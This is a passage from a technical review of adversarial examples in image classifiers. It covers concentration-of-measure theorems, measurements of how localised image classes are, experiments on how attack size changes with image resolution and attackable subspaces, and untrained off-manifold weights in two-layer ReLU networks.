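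Their proof expands the error region in two steps. The first step shows that if the error rate is higher than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose instead that at least half of all inputs are further than b₁ from every error. By concentration, all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that half. Errors make up a larger share than α(b₁), so at least one error would lie within b₁ of an input that is supposed to be further away, which is a contradiction. The second step applies concentration to the expanded region, which now holds more than half of the probability. Expanding it by a further distance b₂ takes in all but a share α(b₂) of inputs.

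For uniform data on the unit cube and an error rate of 1%, each step is about 1.21 long if the attacker wants to reach 99% of inputs. The total is 2.42, again at every n. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the total only to 3.31.

The result applies to any concentrated space. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many, including spheres, normal distributions, groups of rotations, and any distribution whose n inputs are independent of each other. When the inputs are independent, the attacker needs to alter only about √n of them, though possibly by a lot. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows how to find these alterations in polynomial time, so computational difficulty offers no protection in this case. This case does not cover photographs, whose pixels are far from independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*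 (2025), as its title indicates, applies similar geometry to random convolutional networks.

### Starting from a generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, which takes a random list of d normally distributed numbers, called a latent vector, and turns it into an image. Here d serves as the intrinsic dimension and can be far smaller than n. The generator must be smooth, for instance in the sense that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

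Because normal distributions are concentrated, if no class has more than half of the probability, most latent vectors lie close to one whose image the classifier puts in another class. Smoothness makes the two images close as well. More than 80% of images can be moved into another class by a perturbation no longer than 2L. If the images are scaled to the same average length as the latent vectors, about √d, the perturbation is at most about 2L/√d times the average image length. This ratio falls as d rises, provided that L does not rise too. The bound does not depend directly on the input dimension n.

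The altered image in this theorem is one the generator could have produced, so it stays on the data manifold. An attacker who is allowed to leave the manifold can sometimes use a shorter perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a defender can limit this advantage to a factor of two by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image.

They then calculated the limit for a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. For any classifier, a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image length is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. For the networks they tested, about 0.02% was enough after standard training and 0.2% after adversarial training. The limit is therefore 50 to 500 times larger than the perturbations these networks were vulnerable to, so the theorem leaves most of their vulnerability unexplained.

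### Reaching a chosen class

In all these theorems, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong classification. A targeted attack must reach a particular class, which may occupy much less than half of the cube, so concentration does not apply to it directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier assigns at least a fraction V₀ of the cube to every class, where V₀ does not depend on n.

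Their proof also expands the region in two steps. Expanding the target region by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to bring it to about half of the cube. From there, a further distance ε takes in all but a share e^(−πε²). The probability that a random member of another class can reach the target is then at least 1 − U · e^(−πε²), where U is the limit on the density of the class it comes from. The extra distance ε₀ is 0.86 if every region fills at least 10% of the cube, and 1.48 if the smallest fills 0.1%.

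The extra distance does not depend on n, so at a fixed MSE it becomes negligible relative to the rest of the perturbation as n grows. An MSE of 0.001 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 1.75 for 3,072 inputs and 12.3 for 150,528. Adding 0.86 makes the first perturbation 49% longer and the second 7% longer. This fits their attacks on trained networks, where the gap in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks narrowed as the images grew.

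The assumption about V₀ is hard to check. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it reasonable because the m class regions fill an average of 1/m of the cube each, and an accurate classifier must have a region for every class. But nearly all points in the cube are images of static. A network could classify every photograph correctly and still assign almost all of the static to one class, which would leave the other classes with tiny regions.

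### What a robust classifier requires of the data

If the theorem on the cube applied to photographs with a moderate U, it would also apply to people, because a person who sorts images into classes also divides up the cube. Almost every photograph with 150,528 inputs would then lie within a distance of about 1 from an image that the person would classify differently. That distance is a typical change of 0.0026 per pixel, less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and people do not reclassify a picture because of such small changes. Fawzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high d.

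In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that, for inputs inside a ball of radius 1, if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under perturbations of length up to ε, then at least one class must be localised. A class is localised if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a region of volume at most C · e^(−nε), for some constant C. They call this property concentration, but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest when probability is spread out.

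The proof uses the fact that little of a high-dimensional region's volume lies far from its boundary. A robust point must lie inside its class's region, at least ε from the boundary. Removing a layer of thickness ε from any region within the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. If ε is 0.01, this fraction is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 3,072 input dimensions and about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ for 150,528. For the classifier to be robust, nearly all of the class has to fit into the remaining volume.

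Data can easily meet this demand. Suppose a class consists of static whose 3,072 pixel values all stay between 0.05 and 0.95. It fills only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the unit cube, so U is about 10¹⁴¹. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues then guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 10 in Euclidean length, which is half the typical distance between two members of the class.

Localisation is not enough for robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are concentrated. Under this condition, they construct a classifier whose error rate under perturbations of size up to ε is at most δ + γ. It assigns to each class all points within ε of that class's region, except those also within ε of another class's region.

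In one of their examples, on a sphere of radius 1, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The small class's distance from the pole is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of this class over the boundary, whatever n is. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here, because the density of the small class rises without limit towards the pole, which makes U infinite.

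The circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell are also localised and separated, as are the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, which have no volume. A robust classifier exists in both cases. Gilmer and colleagues' networks still learned worse boundaries, and Pal and colleagues' theorem does not give a method for finding a good boundary from training data.

### Measuring localisation in photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators, each generator forming a class (ResynthDB). For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the images vary most, then the next most, and so on. They drew the smallest box along these directions that contained every image in the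 class, and calculated the exponent

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A class with a positive λ fits into a volume of e^(−λn). Equivalently, e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the lengths of the box's sides. The table gives the exponents for an average class and for a single box around all the classes in a collection.

| Images | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
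| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For an average VegSeed class, the mean side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. A class that fits into such a box must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. Putting this value of U into the bound on the cube, and writing γ for the MSE of the perturbation, gives a probability of at least

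1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The bound is informative only if πγ, which comes from concentration, is at least about as large as λ, which comes from localisation. At an MSE of 0.0001, a large value for a successful attack on these images, πγ is about 0.0003, while λ is 0.80. The formula then gives an enormous negative number, which guarantees nothing. A positive result would require an MSE above 0.25, which is more than the MSE from replacing any image with a uniform mid-grey.

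Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that images might lie on a manifold with no volume. They suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel to give the data volume, then applying the theorem to the noisy images. But noise of up to 0.01 in either direction allows a density as high as 50ⁿ, or a λ of 3.9, so the theorem still guarantees nothing. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the dimension, based partly on an experiment with enlarged digits.

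### How far to trust the measurement

The exponents come from very few original photographs. A box fitted to images in n dimensions has no volume unless there are more than n images, and images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 inputs. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 variants of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them, giving at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the real class. In many of the 27,648 directions, the box may therefore reflect the choice of variants more than the variety of vegetable seeds. New photographs would probably fall outside the box, in which case the true λ would be lower.

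The rise of λ with resolution is especially open to doubt. When the number of images is barely larger than n, a sample understates how much the data vary in some directions. With 30,000 independent, normally distributed samples, this effect alone would raise λ by roughly 0.4 between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, out of the measured rise of 2.1. Variants of the same 300 photographs are not independent, so the real effect could be larger. Some rise is still expected, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. A box also has many corners that the class does not fill, which makes λ too low.

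None of this makes the bound on the cube useful. At 32 by 32 pixels, the estimate of λ would have to be about 2,500 times too high before concentration could outweigh λ at an MSE of 0.0001. The measurements are much weaker evidence about whether a robust classifier exists, because that also depends on the separation between classes. An average VegSeed class fills an exponentially small part of the box around all the classes, with a difference in λ of 0.37 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.60 at 96 by 96. But small boxes can overlap, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to assess for real images.

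Their further conclusion that localisation invalidates the assumptions behind concentration-based theorems in general is too broad. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are perfectly localised, yet any classifier with a small error rate on them has errors near almost every point, because probability is concentrated along the sphere itself. The theorems of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues also allow data that fill no volume. To apply Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorems to photographs, one would need the concentration function of the photographs. Researchers have estimated this function for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no study that measured how it changes as the resolution of the same images increases.

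## Experiments that vary the number of inputs or of attackable directions

The theorems do not establish how trained networks behave as image size increases. To test this, some researchers have trained a new network at each image size, while others have kept one network and varied the number of directions in which an attacker may move the input.

### Enlarging digits by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies, so a 28 by 28 digit becomes 56 by 56 when b is 2 and 112 by 112 when b is 4. They proved that this only rescales the best achievable robustness, by a factor of b. Every classifier of the original digits has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε for a given share of a class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits has one within bε for the same share.

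This is because a classifier for one size can be adapted to the other. A classifier for small digits also works on large ones if it first averages each block, which shortens any perturbation at least b-fold. A classifier for large digits also works on small ones if it first copies each pixel, which lengthens any perturbation exactly b-fold. The limit for the large digits is therefore b times the limit for the small ones. Since the number of inputs n grows by a factor of b², the MSE at the limit is the same at every size.

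Networks with ordinary training fell further below this limit as the digits grew, becoming easier to fool even when Shafahi and colleagues measured the perturbations by Euclidean length. After adversarial training, the length needed to fool a network doubled each time the side of the digit doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. The weakness on larger digits therefore came from ordinary training, not from the images. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit, but networks that fell short of it by the same factor at every size would show the same doubling.

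Copying adds no information, so it isolates the effect of extra inputs but cannot show what happens when a larger picture contains more detail. The content of the images may matter more than the number of inputs. Shafahi and colleagues compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The network for the photographs was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

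### Shrinking detailed pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the pictures from their localisation measurements to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Across these sizes, the number of inputs rises 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000, while the subject of each picture stays the same. The pictures are seed photographs (VegSeed, 4,500 images), food photographs (Food-30, 15,000 images) and AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB, 17,411 images).

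They used four architectures. Three are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50). The fourth puts a small trainable classifier on top of CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder, whose weights stayed fixed. Each architecture came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compresses every image as a JPEG before classifying it, and one that first removes noise with a denoising model. With a separate network for each of the four image sizes, this makes 64 networks per collection and 192 in all.

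Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked each network using PGD with up to 5,000 steps. They set no effective limit on the perturbation's length but tuned the step size to keep perturbations short. For each network, they recorded the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE and the corresponding Euclidean length for the most robust of the sixteen networks at each size.

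| Images | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, MSE in millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed, Euclidean length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, MSE in millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| Food-30, Euclidean length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, MSE in millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 |
| ResynthDB, Euclidean length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

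As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the MSE fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB. It also fell at other success rates. On Food-30, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size, so those rows all use the same design. On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes, both adversarially trained. On ResynthDB, it changed from a MobileNet to an EfficientNet and then to CLIP with JPEG compression as image size increased.

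Networks for larger images were usually more accurate on clean images, so they could still be more accurate than networks for smaller images when perturbations were very small. They lost this advantage as the perturbations grew.

### Distortion and distance can move in opposite directions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as n rises, which is true of the distortion per input. For the ResNet-50 on Food-30, the typical change per input value fell from 4.5 to 1.9 steps on the 0–255 scale, so the attack was fainter on the larger images. But the Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 1.97 to 5.22. The decision boundary was further away in absolute terms but 2.4 times closer relative to the Euclidean length of the images.

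The MSE is the better measure of how faint an attack can be, or how it compares with camera noise of a given strength per pixel. The Euclidean length is better for comparison with theorems about absolute distance. For reference, the MSE would stay the same if larger images behaved like copied pixels under the best classifier. It would fall 39-fold if the Euclidean length stayed the same, as it does for typical random networks.

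All sixteen combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30 lie between these two cases. Their MSE fell by factors of 5 to 28, so the Euclidean length rose for all of them. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the MSE fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

On ResynthDB, by contrast, the MSE fell more than 39-fold in seven of the sixteen combinations, all of them with MobileNet or ResNet-50, so the boundary came closer in absolute terms too. The largest fall was for the adversarially trained MobileNet, which was the most robust network at 64 pixels. By 400 pixels its MSE had fallen 342-fold and its Euclidean length had dropped from 0.93 to 0.32. The table doesn't show this because other designs are the most robust at the larger sizes.

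Some of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file, which rounds each input value to one of 256 levels. For the ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ResynthDB, the MSE at 400 pixels was 0.05 millionths, a typical change of 0.06 of the step between levels. At most 1.4% of the input values can then have changed by half a step or more, so rounding would erase nearly all of the perturbation. An attacker who had to save the image would need a larger perturbation.

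### Forcing a chosen class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the attacks with a target class, using every image that did not belong to that class and was not already classified as it. On Food-30, the MSE needed for 90% success, averaged over target classes, was 3.6 times the untargeted MSE at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels, then rose to 3.9 at 400. They consider the ratio at 400 pixels sensitive to numerical error because the perturbations are so small. The hardest target class required between 3.0 and 6.5 times the untargeted MSE, depending on the collection and the image size. In practice, the attack succeeded for every pair of original and target classes.

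These results only partly support their theorem on targeted attacks. The gap in MSE narrowed, but it would also narrow if both values fell by the same factor. The falling ratios on Food-30 and VegSeed are better evidence. However, the theorem allows for a fixed extra Euclidean length at every n, and on Food-30 the extra length rose from 1.7 to 3.2. Part of the gap may also come from the search, since the targeted attack used a fixed step size while the untargeted attack used a tuned one.

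### What else changes with image size

Shrinking an image removes fine detail, so images with more inputs also contain more information. This probably matters most for ResynthDB, where the traces that distinguish one generator from another may be faint. If a network relies on faint traces, an attacker can erase or imitate them with an equally faint perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that reliance on weak cues may strengthen the effect of n, but weak cues could also produce much of the trend by themselves. A useful control would be to enlarge the 64-pixel images to 400 pixels by interpolation and train new networks on them. Each enlarged image would provide 480,000 inputs but no more detail than the 64-pixel original.

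Pretraining is another difficulty because the convolutional networks had learned their filters from ImageNet, usually at a single size of around 224 pixels per side. A filter that spans a few pixels covers a much larger part of the scene at 64 pixels per side than at 400, so the pretrained filters may suit some sizes better than others. Further training on the new images may only partly correct this.

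CLIP's encoder accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software enlarged the two smaller sizes and shrank the two larger ones before encoding them. The MSE on Food-30 still fell 5- to 7-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. The number of values entering the encoder did not cause this drop, because it was the same at every image size.

The strength of the adversarial training may also have varied with image size. The training attack always took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as in the usual Euclidean version of PGD, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. That is an MSE of up to 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400. The networks for larger images would then have been trained on much fainter attacks, which could help explain why fainter attacks fooled them. This difference can't explain the fall in MSE for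 networks without adversarial training.

Finally, every figure is an upper bound found by a search, and a step size that works well at one image size may overshoot at another. Tuning the step size reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The trend is consistent enough across architectures that the search alone is unlikely to explain it, but the exact factors are less reliable than the direction of the trend.

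### Limiting the attacker to a random subspace

Keeping the network fixed and restricting the attacker avoids most of these difficulties. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change only m of the n inputs, chosen at random. Attackers can be restricted to some of the inputs in practice, for instance when a system combines several sensors and the attacker has access to only one.

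They found that the success rate does not depend on the budget ε and the number m separately, but almost entirely on the single quantity

ε · (m/n)^(1/q).

Here q is 2 for the Euclidean norm and 1 for the maximum norm. In general, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1 for a p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. An attacker who controls 10% of the inputs therefore needs about 3.2 times the Euclidean budget, or 10 times the maximum-norm budget, to succeed as often as one who controls them all.

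The formula follows from the boundary distance of a linear classifier, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. If an attacker can change only m of the n inputs, only the weights of those m inputs count. The dual norm is the q-th root of the sum of |wᵢ|^q, and m randomly chosen inputs contribute on average a fraction m/n of that sum. Restricting the attacker to them thus multiplies the dual norm by about (m/n)^(1/q) and the distance by about (n/m)^(1/q). For q above 1 this is an approximation, because taking the root before averaging gives a different result from taking it afterward, but the difference is small if m is large and the sum isn't dominated by a few weights.

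Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a nine-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image they drew a new random set of inputs and ran PGD for 16 steps. They used 32 budgets and 32 values of m on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 8 of each on a sample of 10,000 ImageNet images. Each m gives a separate curve of success rate against budget. Rescaling by the formula makes the curves nearly coincide for both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. On MNIST they also tried random subspaces not aligned with individual pixels and got similar results for the Euclidean norm.

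Success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs. The formula contains no threshold, and the point at which success drops depends on the size of the attacker's budget, so the 10% figure does not apply generally. An attacker with a large budget can lose control of most of the inputs and still succeed nearly every time.

With some standard step sizes, the perturbation stopped well short of the maximum permitted length, ε. Godfrey and colleagues therefore chose the step size by treating the attack as a random walk. For the Euclidean norm, this gives a step of 2ε/√T for T steps, or ε/2 for 16 steps. For the maximum norm, the step also has to shrink slowly as m grows. Without such a correction, researchers could mistake an effect of the attack's step size for an effect of dimension.

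### Where the scaling law fails

The law breaks down for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Here q is infinite and the exponent 1/q is zero, so the number of available inputs should not matter. This is because the best attack on a linear classifier puts the whole allowed change on the input with the largest weight, and a large random subset usually contains a weight almost as large. On MNIST, the curves came together when m was a large fraction of n, but attacks succeeded less often when m was small.

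Godfrey and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the largest weight in a subset from a normal distribution. The correction worked for the smallest subsets but was too strong for moderate-sized ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so the search was probably failing to find it.

Godfrey and colleagues take the law's success with the other two norms as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. The evidence is consistent with this view but does not rule out other explanations. For the Euclidean norm, Fawzi and colleagues had already derived the same √(n/m) scaling for curved boundaries with small curvature.

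Godfrey and colleagues also suggest that restricting an attacker to m dimensions is effectively equivalent to having data with only m dimensions, but the resolution experiments contradict this. For a fixed network, the law implies that an attacker with 39 times as many available inputs can use a Euclidean perturbation 6.25 times shorter. On Food-30, attacking a ResNet-50 trained on 39 times as many inputs instead required a perturbation 2.6 times longer. Training on larger images also changes the weights and the margin, and on Food-30 those changes more than offset the effect of the additional inputs.

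The law may still help to explain the results for CLIP. An attacker who changes a 64-pixel image has only 12,288 independent directions among the encoder's 150,528 inputs. If those directions were random, the attack would need an MSE 12 times higher at 64 pixels than at 224, which is more than enough to account for the observed fall. But they are not random, because enlarging a small image produces only smooth changes. The fall also continued between 256 and 400 pixels, where the attacker already had as many directions as the encoder has inputs. Lost detail or the resizing method must therefore have played some part.

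### Directions chosen for their short distance

A random subspace is a weak choice for an attacker. Paiton and colleagues measured successive perpendicular perturbations, which span a subspace where the boundary is much closer. They found each perturbation with a numerical optimiser that minimises its length together with a term that rewards classification error, while keeping every pixel value within its limits. Earlier studies often built perpendicular directions first and then clipped the pixel values. Paiton and colleagues show that clipping changes the angles between the directions. In a sample of 100 MNIST images, no pair of the clipped directions was truly perpendicular.

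The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 when the attacker may move each image a given Euclidean distance along the first or the tenth direction. The adversarial training used perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5.

| Euclidean length | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
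|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

After ordinary training, a perturbation of length 0.1 along the first direction fools the network on nearly half of the images. One of length 0.25 along the tenth fools it on about nine in ten. In a random subspace of ten dimensions, the shortest perturbation that fools the network would typically be about 17 times as long as the boundary distance, or roughly 1.8 for a distance of 0.1. It is therefore hard to judge the risk from the number of attackable directions without some knowledge of which directions they are. A sensor with few inputs may still let an attacker fool the network easily if the network depends heavily on it.

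For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations become visible at around the twentieth direction.

Paiton and colleagues checked whether the boundary is also close between these directions. In each subspace, they sampled 100 random combinations of the directions found so far (up to 50 directions) and searched along each combination for the boundary. The boundary was usually only a little further away than along the directions themselves. But they could include only crossings that kept every pixel value within its limits, which in some subspaces left as few as 40% of the combinations for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The omitted combinations may have had more distant crossings, so the averages may overstate how uniformly close the boundary is.

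They also measured the curvature of the boundary, using networks with smooth units so that the second derivatives exist. Around each crossing, the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent much more sharply within the chosen subspaces than within random ones. Most random directions miss the few in which the boundary bends sharply, which may explain why a law derived from a linear classifier works so well for random subspaces even though the boundary is not flat.

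The results on MNIST were broadly similar, but the boundary was much further away. At a Euclidean length of 2 along the first direction, the adversarially trained network still classified 69% of digits correctly, compared with 3% of images for the equivalent CIFAR-10 network. The optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of digits, but 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Digits have about a quarter as many inputs as CIFAR-10 photographs but are also much simpler, so this comparison, like that of Shafahi and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of n.

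### Measuring the volume close to the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure how much decision boundary a region contains, rather than how far away the boundary is. They draw random points from the region and run FGSM, the single-step attack, on each with a very small budget ε. The share of points whose class changes estimates the share of the region's volume within ε of the boundary. FGSM misses some crossings, so the estimate tends to be too low.

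A formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 relates this volume to the boundary's area. The volume within a Euclidean distance ε of a smooth surface of n − 1 dimensions is 2ε times the surface's area, plus terms that depend on curvature and shrink at least as fast as ε³. For a small ε, the volume is therefore nearly proportional to the area. The number of random points needed for a given accuracy does not depend on n. With 100,000 points, the chance that the estimated share is wrong by one percentage point or more is a few in a billion. If the share is very small, though, even an error of less than one percentage point could be larger than the share itself.

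Burfitt and colleagues define three regions. The first is the whole unit cube, which they left out of their main results because most of it is far from any real image, and the gradient there is often too close to zero for FGSM to work. The second consists of small boxes around the training images, in which each pixel value can vary by up to 0.2 in most experiments. The third consists of similar boxes around points on the boundary between two training images of different classes. They find these points by repeatedly halving the line between the images.

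They used the method to study dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve accuracy on new images. They trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with dropout rates from 0 to 50%, using ten random initialisations in each case. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was smallest at, or slightly below, the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern. Because image size was fixed within each collection, these results do not show how the volume changes with n.

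Comparing results across image sizes would require correcting one of Burfitt and colleagues' theorems. FGSM limits the maximum norm, while Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. To connect the two, they calculate the average ratio of Euclidean to maximum-norm distance from a point to a random flat boundary, and conclude that it approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as n grows. But the ratio cannot be below 1, because the Euclidean length of a change is at least as large as its largest component. The distance formula for linear classifiers gives a ratio of about √(2n/π), so the theorem appears to omit a factor of √n.

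This factor is the same for every network when n is fixed, so it does not affect the dropout results. It would matter a lot in a comparison across image sizes. A maximum-norm budget of 0.001 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.04 for 3,072 inputs and 0.31 for 150,528. The same budget would therefore make the layer around the boundary seven times thicker for the larger images, and the boundary would appear to have grown even if its area had not changed.

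## Directions that leave the data manifold

The intrinsic dimension d of photographs is much smaller than the number of inputs n, so almost every direction in which an attacker can move a photograph leads away from the data. A network's accuracy depends only on its answers on the data, so good accuracy is little evidence of how the network behaves in those directions.

### Weights that training leaves alone

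Suppose all the data lie in a d-dimensional subspace that passes through the origin of the n-dimensional input space. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a list of weights w. When gradient descent processes a training point x, it changes w by

−η · s · x,

where η is the step size and s is a single number, the derivative of the loss with respect to w·x. The label, the loss function and all the later layers affect only s. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training point, and the sum of all updates stays in the subspace of the data.

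The weights have a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. Like the weights on irrelevant inputs in a linear model, it contributes nothing to w·x for any x in the subspace, so it has no effect on training loss or test accuracy.

This argument holds for networks of any depth if the first layer is fully connected. It is weaker for convolutional networks, whose filters receive small patches of the image. Only directions missing from every patch stay untrained, and patches of photographs probably vary in most of their few dozen dimensions. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, can also push weights out of the subspace, unless the perpendicular directions correspond to individual inputs that are always zero.

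### A boundary crossing in a small network

Consider a network with 101 inputs. The first input is 10 for one class and −10 for the other, and the remaining 100 are always zero. The network has two hidden units, and its score is

N(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x),

with positive scores for the first class. Before training, the first input has a weight of 0.1 in one unit and −0.1 in the other. Every other weight is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, a typical initial size for 101 inputs. Suppose that the two units' weights have opposite signs on exactly 50 of the zero inputs. Training changes the weights on the first input to 0.2 and −0.2 and leaves the rest alone.

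On the data, the score is now 0.2 times the first input, so the two classes score 2 and −2 and the boundary lies halfway between them. An attacker who changes only the first input has to move it by 10 to reach the boundary. The attacker can instead change the 50 zero inputs whose weights have opposite signs, moving each by 0.4 in the direction that lowers w₁·x and raises w₂·x. Each product changes by 50 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2, which brings both to zero, and any further movement flips the class. This perturbation has a Euclidean length of 2.83. Changing the first input as well would shorten it only slightly, to 2.72.

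### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that such perturbations exist for any data in a linear subspace. Their network has h hidden units and no bias terms. The first-layer weights start with a variance of 1/n, and training changes only that layer. With high probability, a perturbation perpendicular to the data changes the class of a point x and has a Euclidean length of at most

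8√2 · |N(x)| · (h/k) · √(n/(n − d)),

where k is the number of units that are active at x and push the score towards the other class.

The last factor contains the codimension, n − d. The factor is 10 if the codimension is 1% of n, 1.41 if it is half of n, and 1.004 for 3,072 inputs and a d of 26. Increasing the codimension therefore lowers the bound substantially only while most directions still lie within the data manifold. For images, the factor is close to its minimum of 1.

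The size of the score matters more. Melamed and colleagues used the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the score grows, so training almost stops once the scores are moderately large. As a result, the scores of the least confidently classified training points grow only like a power of log n, where n is the input dimension. If the inputs have length √n, the perturbation becomes very short relative to the input as n rises, as it does in random networks.

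The same direction works for every data point, except that its sign flips between the two classes. It is the sum of the perpendicular weights of all units that lower the score, minus the sum for all units that raise it. The attack in the small example uses this direction.

The theorem is more useful for showing how the bound scales than for the values it gives. If a quarter of the units are active and push the other way, the bound is about 45 times the score, while the length of the input, √n, is only 55 for 3,072 inputs. The proof requires a codimension of at least 32(h − 1)log(h²n), which allows at most 8 hidden units for 3,072 inputs and about 200 for 150,528. Melamed and colleagues consider this requirement a limitation of their proof technique.

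### Shrinking the leftover weights

If the leftover weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular part of the network's gradient at a data point is at most β√(2(n − d)), where β is the standard deviation of the initial weights. Reducing β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) lowers this limit to 1/√n. In the small example, starting with weights ten times smaller and training to the same 0.2 and −0.2 would lengthen the shortest perturbation from 2.72 to 9.4, close to the full distance of 10.

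A penalty on the squared size of the weights has the same effect, but more slowly. Each training step multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With 3,072 inputs and ηλ = 0.0001, these weights would take about 44,000 steps to shrink to the size of the smaller initial weights.

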